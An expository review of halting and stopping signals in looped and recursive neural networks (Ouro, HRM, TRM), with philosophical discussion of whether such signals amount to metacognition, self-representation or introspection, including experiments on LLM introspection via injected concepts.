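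Waiting also failed to prevent errors. Expressions that ran all six loops got the final answer, which was almost always right, so nearly all of the mistakes came from expressions that the rule stopped early. The rule stopped at most a fifth of expressions early, since the average was 5.80 loops. Half a percent of all answers were wrong, so at least one in 40 of the expressions it stopped early were stopped too soon. The confidence rules stopped far more expressions early and made almost no mistakes.

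Movement in the state was also a weaker sign of difficulty than the network's uncertainty. In the networks trained with equal weight on each loop, the rank correlation between uncertainty and the number of operations was 1.00, while the correlation for movement averaged 0.35 and varied widely between training runs. In the networks trained with more weight on early loops, the correlations were 0.98 for uncertainty and 0.69 for movement.

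These figures come from one kind of small network on one task, and the 5.80 depends on the chosen threshold. A looser threshold would have stopped the loop sooner, probably with more mistakes. Confidence was also unusually reliable here because the network was almost always right. A less accurate network, such as a puzzle solver that settles on a wrong answer, could be confident and mistaken. The result still shows that a network can have its answer long before its state settles, so settling time can greatly overstate how long the network took to reach its answer.

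### Twelve comparisons on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues couldn't change how Ouro was trained, so they compared ways of stopping the released models. They used six multiple-choice tests and both model sizes. For each test and model size, they chose the best simple rule and its threshold on one set of questions, then compared that rule with the gate on another set.

| Model and test | Gate: accuracy, loops | Simple rule: accuracy, loops | What the rule reads |
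|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 67.6%, 3.75 | 67.3%, 3.86 | Change in the state |
| 1.4B, ARC-Easy | 82.9%, 2.72 | 83.2%, 2.69 | Change in the state |
| 1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 59.8%, 2.65 | 59.5%, 3.12 | Confidence |
| 1.4B, OpenBookQA | 42.8%, 3.13 | 41.6%, 2.95 | Change in the state |
| 1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8%, 3.94 | 72.9%, 3.13 | Change in the state |
| 1.4B, CommonsenseQA | 74.7%, 3.43 | 74.9%, 3.93 | Change in the state |
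| 2.6B, MMLU | 74.4%, 3.33 | 74.7%, 3.30 | Confidence |
| 2.6B, ARC-Easy | 87.2%, 3.68 | 87.2%, 3.92 | Change in the state |
| 2.6B, ARC-Challenge | 66.6%, 3.38 | 65.8%, 2.90 | Confidence |
| 2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4%, 3.78 | 41.6%, 2.63 | Change in the state |
| 2.6B, HellaSwag | 77.5%, 2.93 | 77.6%, 3.69 | Change in the state |
| 2.6B, CommonsenseQA | 81.1%, 2.49 | 80.5%, 2.37 | Confidence |

The simple rule was more accurate and used fewer loops in three of the twelve comparisons. The gate did better in three others, counting the larger model on ARC-Easy, where it matched the rule's accuracy with fewer loops. In the remaining six, the more accurate method used more loops; it was the gate in four and the rule in two.

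Many of the differences are a few tenths of a percentage point and come from single runs. The researchers could also pick the best of several rules for each test, while there was only one gate. These results suggest that the gate performs about as well as a well-chosen simple rule. On the versions of Ouro trained for reasoning, a simple rule did best in most of the twelve cases and the gate did best in the rest. Ouro's gate therefore avoids the severe failure of the gates in the arithmetic networks, although it was also trained together with its model at first.

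The ranking of the rules also differs from the arithmetic results. A measure of change in the state was the best simple rule in eight of the twelve comparisons, and confidence was best in the other four. The size of the latest change in Ouro's state is therefore a useful guide to when to stop, even though the state generally doesn't reach a fixed point. The gate may have learned to detect when these changes shrink, or it may get similar results by using something else in the state. Accuracy and loop counts can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would compare the gate's value with the size of the latest change for each token, then check whether the gate still predicts improvement among tokens whose states changed by the same amount.

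## Small recurrent puzzle solvers that settle on wrong answers

Ouro's exit gate learns from how much each loop reduces the prediction error. Two small puzzle solvers instead have halting units that learn directly from whether the current answer is right. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a 27-million-parameter network of the same name (HRM). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 5 to 7 million parameters on most tasks. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles with only 1,000 for training, HRM solves 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM solves 87.4%.

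### A halting unit that learns correctness

HRM has a low-level module and a high-level module. A run has up to 16 segments, each made of two cycles. In each cycle, the low-level module updates twice and the high-level module once. After each segment, an output layer turns the high-level state into a complete answer, and the next segment continues from the same state.

After each segment, the halting unit takes the high-level state as input and outputs two values between 0 and 1, one for stopping and one for continuing. The target for stopping is 1 if every cell of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the unit's two values after the next segment. If the values are 0.3 for stopping and 0.6 for continuing, another segment runs.

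These targets include no penalty for extra segments. Both are close to 1 if a puzzle is solved and stays solved, and close to 0 if it will never be solved. The stopping value therefore estimates whether the answer is right, and the gap between the two values estimates whether waiting would help.

TRM keeps only the stopping value. Its halting unit learns to estimate the probability that the current answer is correct, so the value is a confidence signal, and the network stops when it exceeds 0.5. Dropping the other value removed the need for a second pass through the network at each training step and made no significant difference to accuracy (86.1% before and 87.4% after).

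Both networks use this signal mainly in training. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that HRM runs fewer than two segments on the average Sudoku during training, which leaves time for more puzzles, but all 16 at test time. When she trained TRM without early stopping, accuracy on new puzzles fell considerably, probably because the network spent too long on the same examples. A false halting value would change what the network learns, but not its answer to a test puzzle.

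Neither network's targets depend on how much the state is changing. A unit that matched them perfectly would accept a right answer while the state was still changing and reject a wrong one after the state had settled. A convergence rule would reject the first and accept the second.

To train their model, Wang and colleagues trace errors back through only the last update of each module, a shortcut they justify by assuming that the state has reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that in Wang and colleagues' plot the high-level state is still clearly changing at every step. Tracing errors back through a full round of updates instead raised TRM's accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the updates with a method that solves for the fixed point lowered accuracy, so a network can learn to give right answers without settling.

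### How much halting and refinement contribute

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) tested HRM on grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, compared with the 41% claimed for public ones. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time. In the table, a loop is one segment.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
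|---|---|
| Two loops instead of one | 13 percentage points |
| Eight loops instead of one | Score doubles |
| HRM instead of an ordinary transformer of the same size | About 5 percentage points |
| Learned halting in training instead of a fixed 16 loops | A few percentage points at most |

Repeated refinement therefore contributed far more than the halting unit or the two-module design. Much of its benefit came from using it during training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with a single loop. Adding loops at test time made less difference.

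ARC Prize left open whether learned halting could improve answers at test time or only save computation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) modified HRM to stop at test time too, noting that it otherwise keeps updating after it has solved a puzzle. On some puzzles, those extra updates make the answer worse.

### Leaving a right answer and resting on a wrong one

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, by Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu, examined what HRM's state does after it reaches an answer. On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept a right answer once it had found one. Ren and Liu then took completed Sudokus and blanked out one row or one cell. HRM was stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles. In one example, the answer was right after the first two segments, but later updates made it wrong. In another, HRM never solved a puzzle with one empty cell.

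Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training, which rewards each segment for solving a hard puzzle outright and gives the model little practice at leaving an almost finished grid alone. When they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, these failures disappeared and accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

On hard puzzles, some runs found the solution within a few segments, while others stayed near one state for many segments before jumping to the solution. In failed runs, the state wandered, oscillated, or settled on a wrong answer.

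To see how this happens, Ren and Liu started HRM on the same puzzle from many different states. The state moved towards the closer of two attractors, one right and one wrong. When it started near the right one, HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments.

They also counted the conflicts in each answer. A digit that appears k times in a row, column or box adds k − 1 to the count, so a legal Sudoku scores zero. The wrong attractor lay in a shallow dip in this count, which rose slightly on the way to the solution before falling to zero. This resembles the spurious states of memory networks. However, the researchers calculated the count themselves, and they caution against concluding that HRM minimises it.

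To remedy this, they ran HRM several times in different ways and took the most common answer. One method used ten versions of the network saved during training. Another relabelled the input, for example by exchanging the digits of a Sudoku or swapping the start and end of a maze.

| Method | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 92.1% |
| Relabelled inputs | 73.2% | 76.7% |
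| Both | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| Both, with easier training puzzles added | 96.9% | – |

Here the halting unit does affect test answers, because a run counts in the vote only if the unit stops it within the limit. If the unit often stopped runs on wrong answers, those answers would be counted too. Comparing this vote with one that included every run would show how much the unit helps.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing" instead of reasoning, partly because the error on a single puzzle stays flat for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) instead describes HRM as gradually refining a solution. In their tests, the average number of wrong cells fell steadily over 16 segments. But Ren and Liu also found smooth averages, and sudden drops on individual puzzles at different times can produce them, so a smooth average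 is consistent with both descriptions.

Rodrigues and Kang also found that a simple linear readout could predict from HRM's final state whether each cell was right, with about 90% accuracy, though high accuracy is easier to reach because most cells are right anyway. Removing the directions the readout used from the state did no more damage than removing random directions. A halting unit may therefore be able to read information about correctness that the solver itself doesn't depend on.

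### Unfinished runs and better fixed points

A network that gives a wrong answer after 16 steps may be unfinished rather than trapped. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of TRM for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% in one version and from 74.4% to 91.9% in the other, so more than two-thirds of the apparent failures in each were unfinished.

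In the first version, the network's low-level state at step 16 was changing by a median of 2.5% per step on puzzles it had already solved and 76% on puzzles it solved later. On puzzles it never solved, the state typically kept changing to the end. Settling was therefore a good sign of success here, but a state that kept changing didn't show whether the network needed more time or would never solve the puzzle.

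The high-level state was also still changing quickly when the network solved a puzzle. In puzzles solved late, it changed by a median of 24% on the step before the solution and 88% on the step that produced it, and slowed down only afterward. A rule that halts the network when changes become small therefore can't stop it at the moment the answer becomes right.

Krishna and colleagues found that the state kept wandering in most failures, whereas Ren and Liu emphasised false attractors. The two groups studied different networks, and Ren and Liu's plots show only two dimensions of the state, where a moving state can look still. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows that false attractors do exist. It gives 51 computer-assisted certificates in networks for 4 × 4 Sudokus, each showing a wrong attracting fixed point that disappears when the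 input changes enough. The researchers selected these cases, so the certificates don't show how common such points are in larger solvers.

Later designs try to make fixed points trustworthy. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) mentions one that trains the fixed points to be solutions and another that forces the state to converge. Forcing convergence with a contraction leaves only one fixed point for each puzzle, which rules out other attractors, but that point could still be a wrong answer.

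In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) trained a solver without a halting unit. It keeps each part of its state at a fixed length and stops when the next update would turn every part by less than a set angle. It solves 96.6% of Sudoku-Extreme, and when it stops on a Sudoku by this rule, its answer is right at least 99.7% of the time. A run that never meets the rule may still have the right answer. With suitable training, convergence can be an excellent sign of correctness, although the rule measures only how much the state would move.

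### Stopping by an internal count

A network can also stop at the right time without checking its answer or settling. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then produce an end marker. The networks received no input after the instruction, so their state alone had to determine when to stop copying. They had no separate halting unit, and stopped when the end marker scored higher than every ordinary symbol.

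In five networks with a standard nonlinear update, the state encoded the number of steps left. A network that had finished two of four copies was in nearly the same state as one that had finished one of three, since both had two copies left. The distance between such states averaged about a sixth of the distance between states one copy apart.

Dräger then tested whether this count controlled when the network stopped. Using one set of sequences, he fitted a transformation that turns a state with a given number of copies left into the matching state with one fewer. He applied it between copies on new sequences and let the unchanged network continue. The network stopped exactly one copy early in 99.5% of runs, and in 94.4% the entire shortened output was correct. When he fitted the transformation to mismatched sequences, no output was entirely correct.

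Five linear networks kept time differently, using states made of 64 pairs of numbers, each pair rotating at its own fixed rate. The instruction's effects on the end marker through these pairs largely cancel during copying and add up near the end. Rotating each pair's contribution by a random angle left at least 99.9% of the copied symbols correct, but the network stopped on time in fewer than 5% of runs. Adding multiples of one fitted direction to the state could set the number of copies from one to five, although training had included only two to four. This gave a fully correct output in 91% to 97% of runs, while adding random vectors of the same size almost never worked.

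These networks received the count as an instruction. Every sequence had the same length, so Dräger can't tell whether they track copies and positions separately or run a single countdown. The result shows that a network's state can hold a count that determines when the network stops, but it doesn't show that HRM or TRM counts steps.

### Telling the explanations apart

A puzzle solver's halting unit could easily seem to detect correct answers when it only counts steps. More puzzles are solved at later steps, so such a unit would give higher values to right answers on average. To rule this out, an experimenter has to compare right and wrong answers at the same step.

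Puzzle difficulty has to be checked separately. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, by Sumin Park and T. Konstantin Rusch, reports correlations of only 0.20 to 0.37 between Sudoku difficulty and the time a convergence rule takes to stop. Krishna and colleagues found that the puzzles TRM never solved had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the rest. Ratings made for people or conventional programs may not match what is hard for the network, so difficulty may still have an influence despite the weak correlations.

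Experiments like those above can separate the possibilities if researchers record the halting value at every step.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two relabelled versions of a Sudoku, one solved and one not, at the same step | Difficulty and elapsed steps | Correctness, and often convergence |
| States at rest on right and wrong answers, at the same step | Convergence and elapsed steps | Correctness |
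| One puzzle started near the solution and far from it, each read when first solved | Difficulty and correctness | Elapsed steps |
| A solved run with and without a slow oscillation, at the same step | Difficulty, correctness and elapsed steps | Convergence |

Park and Rusch have already carried out the last manipulation. They removed a slowly fading oscillation from a solver's state near a solution and let the normal updates continue. The state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. If a halting unit's value rose after this change, the unit would be responding at least partly to convergence, even if it had been trained to predict correctness.

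## Whether the signal informs the system about itself

A halting unit that responds to convergence is responding to a property of the network's own state, but it doesn't necessarily inform the network about that state. The eight cases differ in how close they come to doing so.

| Case | Signal | What it tracks | What reads it | What changes if someone alters it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's overloaded network | Number of units that change early on | Resemblance to stored patterns | An outside observer | Nothing in the network |
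| Memory networks with a controlling system | Number of units changing during recall | Whether recall is nearing a stored pattern | The controlling system | The noise, and through it the recall |
| Decision networks | Gap between the two firing rates, or their sum | Strength of the evidence | Researchers, or a second network in Insabato's model | The calculated confidence, or the decision to wait |
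| Human memory | Ease of retrieval | Past encounters with an item, and recent practice | The person, by an unknown mechanism | Judgments about the item |
| Adaptive computation time | Halting value | A learned trade-off between error and computation | The stopping rule and the weighted average | The number of steps, the answer and later states |
| Arrabal-Campos and colleagues' networks | Stopping distribution | Success, or perhaps only problem length | The weighted average | Almost nothing if problems exchange distributions, but a lot if the weights become flat |
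| Looped language models | Change in Huginn's prediction, or Ouro's exit gate | Stability of the prediction, or expected improvement | A stopping rule | The number of loops, and sometimes the prediction |
| HRM and TRM | Stopping value | Whether the current answer is right | The training procedure | What the network learns, but not its test answers |

In every case, the signal depends on activity inside the system and predicts something useful, such as whether an input is old or an answer is right. The cases differ most in the last column, but also in how closely the signal relates to settling. Huginn's rule and the controlling system both measure change, while TRM's halting unit learned to predict correctness.

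### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for it

In 1993, the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith distinguished knowledge in a network from knowledge for the network. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) explain the difference with a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained in 1986 on two family trees, one Italian and one English. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian, but after training some internal units responded to nationality. This information helped the network produce the right name, but the network couldn't use it for anything else, such as sorting people by nationality. The knowledge was therefore in the network but not for it.

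Cleeremans and colleagues added a second network that takes the first network's internal activity as input. In their first simulation, a small network learned to recognise ten digits using five internal units. The second network received only the activity of those five units and had to reproduce the activity of all 35 units in the first network, including its input and output. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the second network had reduced its error by a larger proportion than the first had. Cleeremans and colleagues conclude that the internal activity became informative to an observer before the first network could make full use of it. But the two networks had different tasks, so their errors are hard to compare. With only ten digits, the second network could also have memorised ten patterns.

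In the other simulation, the second network had to bet on the first one's answers, high if the answer was right and low if it was wrong. Its betting got worse for the first 40 passes and then improved. At the worst point, the first network's answers and the second network's bets were each right about half the time.

The second network could have produced this result without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Early in training, when the first network is right about 10% of the time, always betting low succeeds about 90% of the time. As the first network improves, this policy gets worse, until at 50% accuracy it does no better than chance. Switching to high bets then makes the success rate rise again. Cleeremans and colleagues found mostly low bets early on and mostly high ones later. They suggest that around the worst point the second network began to learn differences between right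 and wrong internal states. Comparing its bets on right and wrong answers at the same stage of training could test this.

The second network also sends nothing back to the first, so the first recognises digits the same way with or without it. The second network's bets give the combined system knowledge only if something uses them. In Insabato's model, for example, the simulated rat uses the confidence network's output to decide whether to wait.

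A settling time that only an experimenter measures is not even knowledge in the network. The nationality units in Hinton's network affect which name it produces. Individual changes in a memory network also affect what happens next, but the number of steps it takes to settle has no effect until something counts them. If a counter were connected to a stopping rule, the count would have one fixed effect, much as the nationality units do. To be knowledge for the system in Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's sense, the count would also have to be something the system could use for other purposes, such as hedging an answer or asking for help.

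HRM's stopping value determines how long training spends on a puzzle, and Ren and Liu also used it to decide which runs could vote on an answer. But they set up the vote themselves, and HRM had not learned to use the value this way.

### The input, the answer or the state

Whether a halting signal is wrong depends on what it is about. Suppose a halting unit gives a high value on a Sudoku after three steps. The value could mean that the puzzle is easy, that the answer is right, or that the state has settled. If the network has solved a hard puzzle but its state is still changing, the signal is correct on the second reading and wrong on the other two.

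Correlations can't show which of these readings is right. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, examine theories on which a state represents whatever it is most strongly associated with. They argue that such theories can't distinguish a state that represents another internal state from one that represents an outside stimulus but is regularly caused by that internal state. A halting unit that receives only the network's state raises this problem because all its information about the input comes through that state. Its value therefore can't contain more information about the input than about the state. But the same is true of units in the later layers of an image classifier, and nobody concludes that a unit that detects cats represents the layer before it.

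One alternative is to look at what training selected the signal for. On this approach, TRM's halting value is about the answer, because its training target was correctness. Ouro's gate is about whether another loop would improve the prediction. The halting value in adaptive computation time has no target of its own, so its content is less clear. None of these units had a training target that specified whether the state had settled. A unit could still use settling as a cue, just as a doctor can use temperature to judge whether a patient has an infection.

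### When a signal represents another representation

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, gives a sufficient condition for metarepresentation, the representation of one representation by another. A signal meets it if what would make the signal correct, or fulfil its instruction, concerns the other representation's content. For example, the remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag's form, while the remark that the price is higher than last week's is about its content.

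Shea applies this to dopamine neurons in the midbrain. When monkeys received an unexpected reward, such as a squirt of juice, these neurons fired more. They didn't respond to the reward if an earlier signal had predicted it, and they fired less when a predicted reward failed to arrive. The standard explanation is that they signal the difference between the actual and the expected reward, which then corrects the expectation:

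new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual reward − old expectation)

With a learning rate α of 0.1, an animal that expects 5 drops of juice and gets 7 raises its expectation to 5.2. Shea argues that the error signal has two contents, both about what the expectation represents. It indicates how far the stored expectation differs from the current reward, and it instructs the system to revise the expectation.

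The relative change in a network's state doesn't meet Shea's condition. It compares activity values regardless of what they represent, so it resembles the remark about the printer. Huginn's rule is a better candidate because it compares two predictions about the next token. TRM's stopping value is also a better candidate because whether an answer is right depends on its content. So under Shea's condition, a signal of correctness may be about a representation even when a signal of settling is not.

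TRM's value can also be read more simply, as meaning that these digits complete the puzzle. On that reading, it is about the puzzle and doesn't represent the digits as the network's answer. One could similarly read the dopamine signal as meaning that there is more juice than usual. But the dopamine signal corrects the expectation it evaluates, which favours Shea's reading, whereas TRM's value never corrects the answer.

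### Self-evaluation without concepts of mind

Many philosophers and psychologists take metacognition to mean knowing what one knows. Proust (2019) points out that this would require concepts of mental states and of knowledge. A halting unit plainly lacks these. But Proust thinks a person or animal can evaluate its own thinking through feelings, such as uncertainty, and use them to guide what it does next, without any idea that it has a mind. She calls this procedural metacognition and does not regard it as metarepresentation.

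The controlling system in the memory networks meets the functional part of Proust's account, since it regulates recall without any concept of memory. A halting unit meets it only if its value depends on how the current run is going. If AdaLoop's unit responds only to the type of question, it evaluates the task rather than the network's progress on it. Proust holds that feelings guide this regulation, and the experiments on halting units give no evidence about whether such a unit feels anything.

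Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, distinguishes two kinds of process that researchers call metacognition. Executive processes monitor and control other processes without representing them as mental, while metarepresentational processes represent one's own mental states as mental states. He argues that experiments with animals have provided good evidence only of the first kind.

In one type of experiment, an animal sees a picture and later chooses whether to take a memory test on it. Carruthers suggests that the animal could follow a rule such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever it still has in mind. This rule refers to the screen, so the animal could follow it without judging its own memory. He similarly suggests that an animal declines a difficult choice because it rehearses a response, appraises it as unlikely to succeed and finds it unattractive.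 Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe such behaviour as a response to estimated risk.

This explanation fits halting units easily. TRM's value can serve as an estimate of the risk of giving the current answer. The margin rule for the arithmetic networks compares two candidate answers, and it can be described without mentioning the network's state. Such cases are executive processes at most. A unit that responded to an oscillation in the state would be harder to explain as an estimate of risk if the oscillation didn't affect whether the answer was right. Carruthers could still call it an executive process, since a component can respond to a state without representing it as a state.

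Carruthers also predicts that people who have difficulty representing mental states should still decline hard questions sensibly, but that their judgments of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. He believed nobody had tested this. Researchers could run a comparable test on Ouro by asking the model to write down how confident it is, then comparing how well this and the exit gate's value predict its errors. If the gate's value predicted errors well and the written confidence predicted them badly, the model would have a useful control signal that it could not use in its reports.

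### Irregular states and confident mistakes

Language models can report on themselves, so researchers can test more directly what those reports depend on. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the internal activity of several Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength. They sometimes detected it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept.

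Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that every injected trial was also unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd, without distinguishing a change in its internal activity from any other irregularity. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't alter its activity directly. They couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, so they used open models. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injected trials from normal ones, but they often classified the misleading prompts as injections too. When they were offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

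Lindsey has some evidence that Claude models separate the two sources better. They could copy out a sentence while also naming a concept injected at the same words, at rates well above chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't settle what current models can do.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels calculated from their own activity. In one, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels described how strongly a model held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. Llama-3-70B predicted one set of three labels with 46% accuracy. A simple classifier that received only representations of the words "France" and "Rome", taken before the model had processed them in context, reached 50%. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 48% and 57%. A model can therefore reach this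 accuracy without consulting its internal activity. Singh and colleagues call the missing requirement privileged access, meaning that a report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain.

A halting unit that gives low values on hard puzzles may have learned to recognise them, which requires no privileged access. A unit that gives low values when the network's state is changing quickly may be responding to unusual activity of any kind. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could compare an unusual input on which the state settles quickly with a familiar one on which it has been made to settle slowly.

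Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied a different ambiguity. They trained ten language models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. They then checked whether the predictions followed this accuracy or the model's consistency, which they define as

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

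where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives them. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours. Its accuracy is 97% if the favourite is right and 1% if another option is right.

On topics far from the training questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model on unfamiliar medical topics, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions were much too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic close to the training questions, they followed accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to other subjects.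 They learned to track accuracy later, and only for subjects close to the training questions.

Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition because it uses a property of the model's own state. They call tracking accuracy "third-person" because an outside observer could learn the same thing from the model's record on similar questions. The second network that bet on digits may have had only such a record. TRM's halting unit could combine the two, using the current state and what it learned in training about which kinds of answer tend to be right.

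Like settling, the first-person signal does not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model is as consistent about a firmly held false belief as about a true one, and a puzzle solver can settle just as steadily on a wrong answer as on a right one. The correlations also do not establish privileged access. For a given model, the question determines how concentrated the answers are, so another program might be able to predict consistency from the question's wording.

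### What would count as access

We could conclude that a system has access to its own state if the signal varied with the state while the input stayed the same, and if changing the signal also changed what the system does. The first condition resembles a requirement Lindsey calls grounding, that a model's description of its state would change if the state did.

Observation alone often can't establish the first finding. If a network always starts from the same state and contains no randomness, the input and the number of steps determine its state, so anything that correlates with the state also correlates with the input and step count. An experimenter then has to intervene, for example by starting the network on the same puzzle from different states and recording the halting value at the same step. Ren and Liu varied the starting state in HRM. Huginn starts from random states, so its state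 varies without intervention.

To establish the second requirement, the experimenter changes the signal and leaves the state alone. The exchange test on Arrabal-Campos and colleagues' networks did this, and the answers barely changed. Forcing Ouro's gate to a different value would certainly change where the model stops, but nobody has shown that the gate's value varies with the state when the text and the loop stay the same. The controlling system in a memory network meets both requirements by design, because it measures the actual activity and sets the noise accordingly. In people, Jacoby and Whitehouse's experiment with unnoticed flashes comes close, although the flash was an extra input.

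A very simple mechanism can provide access in this sense. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state exceeds a threshold. The output would depend on the state, and other components could act on it, but it might represent nothing more than a large number. They suggest looking for a signal that generalises as its supposed content requires, that other processes use as information about the model's processing, and that can be separated from its usual trigger.

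A halting unit that supposedly represents settling might instead be responding to the size of the latest change in the network's state, which can be small even when the state is far from its fixed point. If the unit's value is high in such cases, it is responding to small changes. If the value stays low until the state is close to its fixed point, whether a slow approach or an added oscillation causes the delay, the unit is tracking something much closer to settling itself.

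## Same-order awareness or a separate monitor

A halting unit that tracks settling could be part of the state it tracks or a separate component that reads it. Philosophers disagree about a similar question in people, which is whether someone's awareness of consciously seeing a tree is part of that perception or a second mental state about it. Both sides offer theories of consciousness, but each theory also describes a structure that one can look for in a network without assuming that the network is conscious.

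### A second state about the first

David Rosenthal's higher-order theory starts from the commonsense idea that people are always at least somewhat aware of their conscious mental states. Nobody would call a pain conscious if the person were wholly unaware of it. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) explains this awareness by a second mental state, which in Rosenthal's version is a thought such as "I am seeing red". This thought usually isn't conscious itself, because that would require a third state about it.

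Not every thought about your own state makes that state conscious. If a friend tells you that you are jealous, you may believe it without consciously feeling jealous. The higher-order thought therefore has to seem direct, meaning that you notice no inference or observation behind it, and it has to represent you as being in the state.

In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel (2007) raises two problems for this view. First, if being conscious consists only in being represented by a separate state, it adds nothing to what the represented state can do, so consciousness would have no effects. Second, our awareness of our experiences seems immediate, but a perception normally helps to cause the thought about it, so a process comes between them. Rosenthal answers that awareness only has to seem unmediated, which it will if the process is unconscious. Kriegel replies that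 the state is always unconscious before the thought forms, and that a conscious inference can't start from an unconscious state. Every process leading from the state to the thought would therefore be unconscious and meet Rosenthal's condition, so the condition can't identify which awareness makes a state conscious.

### Two parts of one state

The simplest alternative is that a conscious state represents itself. Kriegel doubts that this fits scientific accounts of representation, because they require the thing represented to cause its representation, and a state can't cause itself. He prefers to divide the conscious state into two parts, one of which represents the other. By representing the second part, the first might also represent the whole state, as a painting can represent a cabinet by showing only its front door.

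Kriegel argues that a conscious state is a complex, not just a sum of its two parts. A sum exists whenever its parts do, while a complex also needs them to be connected in a particular way. A molecule is a complex because its atoms can still exist after it breaks up. Kriegel thinks a real process integrates the two parts of a conscious state, and he expects this integration to change what the whole can do, which would make his view testable.

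Robert Van Gulick suggested in 2001 that the higher-order view could drop or weaken the assumption that a conscious state is distinct from the higher-order state that represents it. Kriegel groups Van Gulick's account of "higher-order global states" with his own because both require integration. Closer to Truth, citing Van Gulick, says that theories of this type place self-awareness within the conscious state, which is directed both at the world and at itself. Philosophers disagree about whether these are higher-order theories or rivals to them.

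Rocco Gennaro's wide intrinsicality view keeps Rosenthal's higher-order thought but counts it as part of the conscious state. Kriegel read this as a mere sum, whose parts are united only by our decision to treat them as one state. Gennaro replied that he means a complex, and *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs* (2015) points to feedback loops in the brain that could connect its parts. He limits the view to experiences of the world. He writes in *The 'of' of Intentionality and the 'of' of Acquaintance* that in introspection the conscious thought is entirely distinct from the state it is about.

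### What each theory would require of a network

For Rosenthal, the network would need a component whose state represents the network itself as being in some other state. A value that only rises as activity settles falls well short of this. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2020) requires less, since its higher-order representations need not be thoughts, but it also distinguishes redescribing a state from representing it as a representation. If neuron B's activity indicates neuron A's, a third neuron, C, would have to represent the relation between them. As far as experiments have shown, a halting unit is like neuron B in that it indicates another state without representing that relation.

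Gennaro would require similar content and that both components belong to one state. Kriegel and Van Gulick would add a process that integrates them. The molecule example suggests looking for integration by cutting the connection between the halting unit and the rest of the network while leaving both intact. If the combined system then loses an ability that neither part has alone, that ability depended on the connection.

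A thermostat and a boiler also pass this test. If the wire between them is cut, both still work, but the house no longer stays at a steady temperature. Passing the test therefore shows that two components work as a unit, not that one represents the other.

### The case for a single state

A halting value depends directly on the network's state, because the halting unit computes it from the state's activity values. This is the weakest reason to count the value and the state as one state, since an oven thermometer's reading also depends directly on the oven, yet the two are separate.

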